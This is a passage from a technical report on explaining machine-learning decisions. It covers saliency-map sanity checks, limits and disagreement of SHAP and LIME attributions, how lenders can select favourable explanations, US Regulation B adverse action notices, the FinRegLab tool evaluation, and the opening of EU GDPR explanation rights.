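An explanation of what a model learned should change if the model loses what it learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and produced a new map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. If a map looks the same for the original network as for one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

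Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at one of the network's later layers to mark broad areas of the picture. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

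When Adebayo and colleagues randomized many of a network's layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar to the original. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Integrated gradients multiply each gradient by the change in the pixel's value, so the picture itself stays visible in the map. An auditor looking only at the maps might therefore have accepted an explanation of a network whose learned weights had been randomized.

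A method that produced arbitrary numbers from the network's weights would pass the randomization test, so passing is a low standard. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and differed visibly from those for a randomized network. When a picture has a single object in the middle, a good explanation and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels, so the original test could not easily distinguish them.

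LIME and KernelSHAP work only from the main model's outputs, so their weights will nearly always change when the model does. For them, the test mainly catches practical mistakes, such as a program that explains an old version of the model. Testing a lender's model this way takes little effort. The validator shuffles the repayment outcomes, retrains the model, and checks that the explanation no longer gives the old list of reasons.

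### What an attribution cannot reveal

A reader may still draw a false conclusion from an explanation that passes every test described so far. For some conclusions, there is a proof that no improvement in the calculation would help.

Two made-up credit models score applicants using only their debt ratio and refuse anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant has a debt ratio of 40%, and the reference is a person with no debt.

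| Debt ratio | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (reference) | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 40 | 60 |
| 30% | 45 | 55 |
| 40% (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |

In both models she scores 50, the reference scores 30, and her debt ratio gets an attribution of +20. Under model A, she should reduce her debt. Under model B, reducing it to 30% would raise her score, while increasing it to 50% would get her the loan. The attribution is correct in both cases, but she can't tell from it which model she faces.

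Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are *complete*, which is another name for the efficiency condition on Shapley values, and *linear*, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, each feature gets what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

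- The feature can take a range of values around the case, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. This excludes the yes/no features of the loan example.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, and linear models do not.

The proof works the same way as the table. For any two behaviours near the case that a reader would like to tell apart, such as rising and falling, we can adjust the model's output farther away until both versions get the same attribution, because the model is free to do anything there. A reader who sees only the attribution then can't tell which behaviour the model has. Suppose a reader's rule is guaranteed to flag a feature at least 90% of the time when it matters near the case, whatever the model.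 Then the rule can't be guaranteed to give no flag more than 10% of the time when the feature doesn't matter. Ignoring the explanation and flagging at random 90% of the time does just as well.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions are usually misleading for the models people train, and knowing that the main model is nearly linear would restore much of their value. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could reveal if the output rises or falls as a feature increases, within 10% of the feature's range, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients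 were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

SHAP was never meant to answer such questions, but people use it to answer them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

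Direct queries to the main model escape the theorem because it restricts only what a reader can infer from the attribution. To find out whether the score falls when the debt ratio drops from 40% to 30%, the validator enters 30% and reads the score. Model A returns 45 and model B returns 55. For the broader question of whether the output reacts to a feature anywhere in a range, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying values at random. They prove that n queries can detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

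1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and without false alarms. Here δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. The number grows quickly when several features may matter jointly, and ten features need roughly 20,000 queries. That isn't outlandish, as KernelSHAP used 10,000 for every shipment that it explained in the freight study.

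Queries require access to the model, cover only the questions the validator thinks to ask, and can still involve unrealistic cases. But when the question is about one change to one file, the validator can answer it with a single query and doesn't need an attribution.

### From the model to the world

These tests all compare an explanation with the main model. They don't check whether the model is right about the world, which is what many readers mainly want to understand. For example, a marketing team that explains a model of customer departures usually wants to know why customers leave.

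Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. Of these papers, 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data itself, for example which phone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. Among the 56 papers from leading journals, the share was 16.1%.

Wang and colleagues tested how often such readings would be right by generating 81 artificial data sets from known formulas, training the best model they could find on each, and comparing its explanations with the formulas. On average, the explanations identified the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance well. But in the worst data sets, LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance, and the rank correlation between SHAP's order of importance and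 the true one fell to about 0.5. More accurate models gave better explanations of the data, but even a highly accurate model could give poor ones. Correlated features were the biggest source of error, because a model can predict well from either of two features that move together, whichever one is responsible. Tuning the methods and averaging over several models helped a little.

A researcher with real data can't tell whether theirs is one of the bad cases, because the true formula is unknown. Real data are also likely to be harder. In the simulations, the model had every feature that affected the outcome, but real datasets often leave out important causes.

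In Balfaqih and Arief's freight study, being bound for Nigeria pushed the random forest strongly towards predicting air transport. They suggest port congestion and unreliable roads as possible reasons, but state that the SHAP values do not establish causation. To find out whether a better road would move shipments off planes, a logistics manager would need data on roads.

People could make the same mistake with the loan score. A missed payment adds 40 points to the score when the debt ratio is high, but this doesn't show that missing a payment makes people default. Losing a job may cause both. If so, moving due dates to the day after payday would reduce missed payments and risk scores, but perhaps not defaults. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest causal hypotheses and other methods to test them. The lender could change the due date for a random half of its customers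 and count the defaults in each group.

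## Handling explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods often give different weights for the same decision, and this can happen without a coding error. The loan example has already produced five correct sets of weights for the same refused applicant. D is her high debt ratio, M her missed payment and S her short credit history.

| D | M | S | What the weights describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | Shapley division of the 70 points between her and a clean file |
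| 52 | 32 | 10 | LIME's linear fit to applicants like her, with quarter weights |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | Fall in her score if that one feature changes |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | Shapley division of the 70 points between her and someone with only a missed payment |
| 0 | 40 | 10 | Shapley division of the 50 points between her and someone with only a high debt ratio |

The short history gets 10 in every row because it always adds 10 points and none of the reference applicants has one. The rows differ only on D and M, which produce 40 points together. Averaging the rows would not help, because the resulting numbers (42.4, 26.4 and 10) do not match any comparison, neighbourhood or change to her file.

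### Tracing the disagreement to a choice

Explanations of the same decision can differ because they were made to answer different questions, use different reference inputs, rely on random samples or describe different main models. Each possible cause can be tested with a different check.

The validator can write out each question in full to see whether they differ. The first row divides the gap between two people's scores, while the third gives the effect of one change to one file, so their values of 20 and 40 for the missed payment do not contradict each other.

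*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly. Two explanations of the same model behaviour and the same kind of influence disagree only if they fill in absent features or treat interactions differently. Four queries can show whether D and M interact. Among applicants with short histories, the score is 80 with both D and M, 40 with D only, 20 with M only and 20 with neither. The interaction is 80 − 40 − 20 + 20 = 40, the amount that the methods allocate differently. A result of zero would suggest that the disagreement has another cause. *GRANITE* also looks for regions where explanations agree. In the loan example, applicants with high debt ratios form such a region because a missed payment adds 40 points for each of them.

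To test whether different reference inputs caused the disagreement, the validator recalculates both explanations with the same one. With a clean file as the reference, the fourth and fifth rows both become 40, 20 and 10. The remaining question is which comparison the recipient had in mind.

### Reruns and retrained models

SHAP software often compares the applicant with a random sample of customers, so the ranking of features can change between runs. If all eight types of loan applicant are equally common, her exact values are 25 for D, 15 for M and 5 for S. M would still outrank D in about one run in six with a sample of ten customers, and in about one run in 400 with a sample of 100. Real models usually have more features, some with nearly equal weights, so the ranking changes more easily.

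*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how SHAP explanations vary between runs on four data sets about income, credit and diabetes, using five types of model and samples of 100 reference cases. In one example, a model confidently classified a loan applicant as a bad risk. One SHAP run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. Another run on the same model and applicant listed savings, checking account status and credit history. A lender that ran SHAP once would have given the applicant one of these lists with no sign that the other existed.

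Hwang and colleagues separated two sources of variation by changing one random seed at a time. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. They first kept the trained model and redrew the reference cases, then kept the explainer's settings and retrained the model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the small data sets, and redrawing caused more on the large ones. The separation is imperfect because they could not fully control how KernelSHAP samples sets of features. They also found that the overall distance between two sets of weights could be small even when the top features changed, so a validator should compare the lists of top features as well as the weights.

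Rerunning the explanation for one person takes little time. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. Stability alone is not enough, however, because replacing the sample with a few weighted cluster centres made the runs more alike but could give results that differed sharply from those based on all the training data.

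Different main models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose a second lender uses the score 30D + 30M, refuses anyone with 50 or more, and so refuses exactly the same applicants as the first lender. Compared with a clean file, its Shapley values for her are 30, 30 and 0, and better software won't reconcile them with the first lender's 40, 20 and 10.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares pairs of models that gave the same prediction, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove this disagreement if the outcome depends on interactions between features, because a linear model cannot represent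 them.

The contrast may be smaller in practice. When tree-based models shared the same training data, their rank correlation was exactly 1.000 with no variation, which suggests that some were almost copies of one another. The models also only had to agree on the yes/no answer, which two models can do while producing quite different scores. Two models that gave the same score for every possible input would have identical interventional Shapley values.

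Spieker and colleagues found much less disagreement among their models of house prices and wine quality. Pairs of models had different top features in 10% to 12% of cases with SHAP, and in 3% or fewer with LIME. When SHAP's top features differed, the models' measured sensitivities usually did not differ in the same way, so SHAP may have caused much of the disagreement. These results do not contradict Thackshanaramana's finding about trees and linear models, because all 16 house models were boosted and all 27 wine models were built from trees.

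To check whether explanations disagree because of the choice of model, a validator can retrain the lender's model with several seeds, add at least one model of another type, and explain the same case with each model that is about as accurate as the original. If the reasons change, the original explanation may still be faithful to the lender's model, but the lender can no longer claim that those reasons come from the data alone. The lender should also find out whether the other models would have refused the applicant.

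### How practitioners settle conflicts

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Twenty-four thought that weight sizes could not be compared between methods.

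Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement between two explanations. Four compare the top few features in each explanation. They give the share of features that appear in both, the share in the same position, the share with the same sign, and the share that match on both position and sign. The other two compare any chosen set of features, using the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

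The first three rows of the loan table agree perfectly by all six measures, because each ranks the features in the order D, M, S. Yet subtracting M's weight from the applicant's score of 80 gives a refusal in the first row and an approval in the other two. The last two rows rank the features in opposite orders, so their rank correlation is −1, but they share half of their top two features because S is second in both. A validator should therefore choose a measure that suits how the explanation will be used.

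Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about reoffending, credit, news stories and photographs. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was worse for news stories, where most pairs ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both gave weights to patches of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave weights to single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

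Random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the weights to settle. Much of it probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes near the case, while the second estimates each feature's contribution relative to a reference. Some of the apparent agreement is also uninformative, because the reoffending data had only seven features, and two random lists of five of them share 71% of their entries on average.

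In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the reoffending model and said which they would rely on. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was shown, and gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. Their reasons were mostly that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its output matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Matching intuition is a test of plausibility, and none of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model.

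Fourteen participants said they had met explanations that disagreed in their own work. Seven settled the disagreements with personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two proposed measuring something like fidelity. The sample is small, but it suggests that many analysts choose between explanations without testing either one.

Explanations need testing even when developers make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats agreement between explainers as something developers can adjust when they train the main model. If developers can train for agreement, an auditor cannot treat it as independent confirmation.

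### When the explainer gains from the choice

A data scientist who picks the wrong explanation while debugging harms her own work. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider what happens when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer wants to contest the decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

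1. The bank expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it prefers one that she cannot contest.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and every method makes its own assumptions about what counts as a contribution.
3. The bank can therefore choose among many defensible explanations by varying the method, its settings, the reference data or the main model.
4. An outsider cannot show that the chosen explanation is the wrong one, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

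A bank can keep the debt ratio out of the explanation through its choice of reference, without falsifying anything. Similarly, if it fears a dispute over whether the payment was really late, it can publish the fourth row of the loan table.

Bordt and colleagues show that an ordinary model can be explained in many different ways. For one person in US census data, SHAP gave a large weight to age, while a counterfactual method gave its largest weight to capital gains. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. Researchers have also built discriminatory models whose explanations look harmless.

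The argument is strongest against lists of weights. Even without a single true reason for a decision, some statements about the model hold whichever explanation method the lender uses. For example, the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. But the lender can still choose which facts to mention. It would also have approved her with a lower debt ratio, so it could tell her about either change and leave out the other.

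### Would fixed rules and access solve the problem?

A regulator could specify the method, settings and reference input before anyone applies. Even a simple rule that the reference must be an approved applicant would help. Without it, the lender could compare the applicant with someone who has both a high debt ratio and a missed payment. That person scores 70, so the short history would get all of the 10-point gap. The rule excludes this comparison because the lender refused that person too. It still allows the last two rows of the table, but naming the clean file as the reference would leave only 40, 20 and 10.

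Bordt and colleagues rightly object that uniquely reasonable defaults are hard to find, but a convention can remove the lender's discretion without being uniquely right, as long as the lender doesn't choose it. The protocol also has to fix the number of runs and the random seeds, or the lender could rerun SHAP until it got a list it liked. Even under the protocol, the lender would still choose the main model. If it disliked its reasons, it could switch to 30D + 30M, make the same decisions and report different reasons.

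Disclosure lets readers see the choices behind an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, on the grounds that every attribution rests on assumptions. An expert who reads that the reference applicant also had a high debt ratio will see why D got zero. But the expert cannot recalculate the weights without access to the model, and even full disclosure of code and data would not show which of several defensible explanations is right.

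Customers could try to check the lender by pooling their decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can require an impractically large number of cases. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule plus a region where the rule should match the model, so an auditor needs several cases inside the same region to check one. Regions become tiny as the number of features grows. If a region covers half of all customers on each of 20 unrelated features, it contains about one customer in a million, and a file of 10,000 decisions will almost never include a second case from it. They conclude that a third-party auditor needs more access to the model. Their framework does not cover Shapley values, which have no clear region to check.

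Bordt and colleagues say that the lender's explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model, because she can test the decisions directly for discrimination or other faults. They are right about the loan score, since eight queries reveal everything about it. But a model with 20 yes/no features has more than a million possible inputs, and an explanation might help her decide which ones to test. *XAudit* (2022) found in its experiments that explanations reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, but it leaves approximate and incorrect explanations to future research. In a dispute, the examiner cannot assume that the explanation is correct, so she should treat it as a lead and rely on her own queries.

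## Giving reasons for a refused loan under United States law

A lender in the United States can choose how it works out the reasons for refusing a loan, but the reasons it gives must be accurate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to an explanation. Regulation B implements the act. Section 1002.9 of the regulation covers the *adverse action notice*, which a lender sends after refusing credit or making its terms worse. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the regulation and its official commentary.

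### What the notice must contain

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A thread on a forum for bankers, *reg b adverse action*, quotes section 1002.9(b)(2), under which the reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action." The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell her that she missed the passing score, so in the loan example, "you scored 80 and we refuse at 50" would not be enough.

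The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, applies this rule to scoring systems. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with credit. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

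A surrogate can therefore match every decision and still produce an unlawful notice. For example, the store-card rule at the start of this report would produce one if a lender gave "store card" as a reason.

Sometimes the reason lies outside the model. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused her, the lender must give reasons drawn from what the officer reviewed. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the main factors that lowered a credit score it used, but those factors do not count as the lender's own reasons for refusing.

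### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once gave more specific guidance on machine learning. Its Circular 2022-03 covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of its sample notices. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the CFPB used the first circular to remind lenders to "validate the accuracy" of their explanation method, especially if its explanations only approximate the model.

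On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the compliance burden, and did not identify an error in either circular.

The withdrawal did not change section 1002.9. The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) describes changes to the provisions on disparate impact (neutral practices that harm a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special lending programmes. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, lists the same three major changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In late August 2026 the official commentary still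 contained all the notice requirements described above.

Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, so a lender that stopped checking its explanations because of the withdrawal would be taking a legal risk. Enforcement is more likely to change. The CFPB said it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require, while noting that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers.

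### Two official comparisons, two lists

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

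Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In a linear score, an applicant's shortfall on a factor equals the factor's interventional Shapley value when the same group is the reference input. For example, if a high debt ratio lowers the score by 30 points and half of the group has one, an applicant with a high debt ratio has a shortfall and a Shapley value of 15 points. This is a good argument for using Shapley values in notices, because they extend an accepted method to models that don't assign points to each factor, though the lender still has to choose the group.

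In the loan example, a higher score means more risk, and the worst score that still passes is 40. The only applicants with that score have a high debt ratio (D) and a short credit history (S) but no missed payment (M). These are the Shapley values for the refused applicant, who has all three features and scores 80:

| Comparison group | Average score | D | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who score 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
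| Applicants who score 30 or 40, in equal numbers | 35 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| All applicants, with the eight types equally common | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| All applicants, if 90% have D, 25% have M and 50% have S, independently | 42 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 5 |

With the first group, the missed payment is the only reason. With the third, the debt ratio ranks first. In the last row, the debt ratio ranks below the short credit history, although a lower debt ratio would have got her the loan and a longer history would not.

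The debt ratio gets zero in the first two rows because everyone who only just passes has a high debt ratio. So an official method can leave out a feature that would have reversed the refusal. The commentary says that no principal reason may be left out, but it accepts this method and does not explain how to resolve the conflict. A cautious lender could calculate both comparisons and disclose any feature that ranks high in either. With the first and third groups, the lender would disclose the missed payment and the debt ratio, the two features that could each have changed the decision.

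### From attributions to statements

A lender with a complex model could produce its reasons in this order:

1. Establish which part of the process refused the applicant. If it was a fixed rule or a loan officer, the model's attributions are not the reasons.
2. Choose the comparison group before calculating anything, and write down why.
3. Calculate the attributions with the interventional convention. Conditional values can give weight to a feature that the model never used, and the lender cannot list such a feature as a factor it scored.
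4. Group related features. Suppose three columns for late payments add 8 points each and card use adds 12. Card use ranks first among the single features, but late payments rank first as a group, with 24. A lender that picks the top features before grouping them can miss a reason spread over many columns.
5. Rank the groups by how much they counted against her. If the lender ignores the sign, a long-held account that lowered her risk by 15 points would rank above a missed payment that raised it by 10.
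6. Turn the top groups into statements.

The last step, wording the reasons, is difficult. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often use the reasons suggested in the regulation, such as "length of employment", or similarly broad categories. This reduces their legal uncertainty and reveals less about how they lend. Applicants may also find the broad terms easier to understand. According to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal rules, proper use of the CFPB's sample forms C-1 to C-4 satisfies the requirement for a statement of reasons. But if the lender's model used a factor that is not on the form, ticking the nearest box does not describe what the lender scored. The lender may also have to reduce hundreds or thousands of features to four short phrases.

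### The FinRegLab evaluation

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, tested the first part of this procedure with researchers from Stanford's business school. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard centre. Blattner and colleagues knew of no other public, independent test of commercial explanation tools under consumer credit rules.

They used the credit records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Their two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features, and their two complex models, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used 652. Seven companies took part in the wider study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of them worked on adverse action notices, but the published results do not show which company made which tool. Four companies also supplied their own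 models.

For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the tools had to name the four features that drove the refusal. Five companies did this, and the researchers added four versions of the free SHAP and LIME software. Two tests then checked the lists:

- The neighbour test finds another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features. If these features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too.
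- The perturbation test improves the four features and measures how far the predicted chance of default falls.

The table gives averages for the four tools that ranked features by signed SHAP values, for the three LIME tools, and for four features picked at random:

| | Signed SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours approved | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: change in predicted default | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
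| Complex models: refusals reversed | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: change in predicted default | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Logistic regression: refusals reversed | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, signed SHAP did clearly better than LIME. LIME was little better than chance, and improving the features it named raised the predicted risk on average. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by absolute SHAP value, and ignoring the sign lost much of the method's advantage. They did much worse than signed SHAP on the neighbour test, where the model approved up to 24% of the neighbours. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP on the perturbation test.

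For a lender, the neighbour test is weaker evidence than the perturbation test. People who match on one feature tend to match on the features correlated with it, so a tool could do well on the neighbour test even if it named a postcode when the model had scored the debt ratio. Regulation B requires lenders to give the factor that the model scored, and the perturbation test is better at distinguishing that factor from correlated ones. Signed SHAP also passed a stricter version of the perturbation test, in which its four features had to outperform the four most closely correlated with them.

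The tools often named different features for the same person. On the complex models, two signed-SHAP tools shared 1.8 of their four features on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement among the good tools disappears when related features are grouped. That seems generous, because grouping by type of information raised the SHAP tools' overlap from 1.8 to only 2.25. Grouping by four types of loan product raised it to 3.1, but with so few categories, agreement may not mean much. On the logistic regression, the same grouping raised the LIME tools' overlap from 1.1 to 3.6, higher than the SHAP tools'.

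### Reasons are not advice

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies for a realistic set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Regulation B does not require a notice to include such changes, but many people hope that a notice will help applicants qualify later.

For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per person, which would have reversed 80% of the refusals. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have reversed 36%. The most successful XGBoost plan would have reversed 98%, but with an average of 235 changes per person. The least successful would have reversed 7%, with an average of four. About a quarter of the changes suggested for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

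These figures probably make the task look harder than it is for an applicant who narrowly missed approval. The researchers drew the 3,000 people from all refusals, including people with no real chance of approval, and did not account for how changing one feature can change others. Someone who pays off a credit card improves several features at once, but she might also borrow elsewhere, which would make others worse.

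For about a third of applicants, the four features that a company gave as reasons had nothing in common with the changes it suggested. An applicant who treats the reasons in her notice as advice could spend a year working on the wrong thing. A lender that wants to help her should test specific changes on the model and present them separately from the reasons.

### How far the results still apply

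The evaluation is now useful mostly for its test design. The credit records end in 2017, and the models were less refined than those lenders use. The data provider also hid some feature names, so nobody could test whether the final statements to applicants were accurate. The true reasons were unknown, so the tests could show only that one tool did better than another or better than chance.

LIME's failure on the complex credit models may be partly due to their 652 features, since it did nearly as well as SHAP in Balfaqih and Arief's 2026 freight study, which had only 47. The FinRegLab tests also did not cover the variation between SHAP runs that Hwang and colleagues measured. Because of that variation, a lender that ran SHAP again on the same application could get different reasons from those in the notice it sent.

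### Zest AI's defence of Shapley values

Zest AI, one of the seven companies, sells credit models to lenders and explains them with methods based on Shapley values. It therefore has a commercial interest in persuading lenders and regulators that these methods are accurate. Its *Model Explainability* (2025) calls them "the only defensible way" to explain such models' decisions.

It mainly argues that the CFPB's concern about approximation does not apply to Shapley methods, because they work on the model itself, while LIME explains a simplified copy. This is partly right, since software can calculate Shapley values for tree models exactly, without a surrogate, once the analyst has defined them. But all four rows of the loan table above are exact Shapley values for the same applicant, and they give four different lists, so the lender still has to decide which group to use.

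Zest AI also cites the FinRegLab results and claims that no other approach performed better. This is true of the complex models but not of the logistic regression, where a LIME tool ranked first on the perturbation test.

Zest AI presents its critics as "legacy players" and a handful of academics who want lenders to use simpler models. It cites one of these critics, Agus Sudjianto, who worked on such models at the bank Wells Fargo and co-wrote the study of German credit applicants described earlier, in which SHAP did poorly on the most complicated network. Despite its limits, that study is a reason to test each model's explanations instead of relying on a general proof. The company replies that lenders need computers to work out reasons even for simple models and that simpler models refuse more people who would have repaid. The second claim concerns the choice of model, which a later section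 discusses.

Zest AI tests its explanations by replacing the values of the features behind one stated reason with those of approved borrowers, then scoring the applicant again and generating new reasons. In its example, an applicant called Marie has a 58% predicted chance of default, and the first reason listed is recent late payments. Without the late payments, that chance falls to 27%, and they are no longer among the reasons listed. On a real model, the average improvement in the score ranged from 15% for overdue debts in collection to 53% for the credit limit, and each replaced reason fell between 5 and 16 places in the ranking.

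This test is too easy to pass. If the explanation compares the applicant with approved borrowers, replacing her value for a listed reason with theirs will almost automatically move that reason down the list. The improvement in the score is more informative, but Zest AI reports no comparison with random features or with the reasons it left out. In the loan example, a notice that listed only the short credit history would pass. With a longer history, her score would improve by 10 points and the reason would disappear from the list, but the lender would still refuse her.

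Zest AI's test is also somewhat at odds with the company's criticism of "drop one", the practice of changing one feature and measuring the effect. The company calls this practice inaccurate because it cannot account for interactions between features. That is a fair objection to using it to divide a score among features, but Zest AI's own test changes one group of features at a time and measures the effect.

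### What to keep on file

Section 1002.12 of Regulation B already requires lenders to keep application records. To show that its reasons were accurate, a lender needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation and try to prove it wrong:

- the version of the model, the applicant's inputs, her score, the passing score on that day, and any rule or human decision that applied
- the comparison group, the reason for choosing it, and the date of that choice
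- the software version, its settings and random seeds, and the spread of results over several runs
- the attributions for every feature, including those that the notice left out, and the table that turns groups of features into statements
- the notice itself.

The most useful record comes from testing the individual case. The lender replaces each group of features in turn, whether or not the notice lists it, and records the new score and decision. It should use the same replacement values for every applicant, or at least the same rule for choosing them. For the refused applicant, the scores would be 40 without the missed payment, 20 without the high debt ratio and 70 with a longer credit history. A reader could see from these scores that the first two features mattered to the refusal, and that a notice naming only the third would have misled her. If an unlisted group changes the score more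 than a listed one, the lender should find out why before sending the notice. The cause may be an interaction, the choice of comparison group or an error in the list.

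## Answering a request for an explanation under European Union law

Three overlapping European Union laws let a refused applicant ask how an automated system reached its result, though EU law has no equivalent of the American list of principal reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, the new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, and Article 86 of the AI Act may or may not apply yet. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, has settled much of what the GDPR requires. The other two laws are too new for the court to have done the same, so much of what follows about them is interpretation.

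### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

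When a person asks, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company that controls the processing of their data to say whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. If it does, it must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for them. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise and in plain language.

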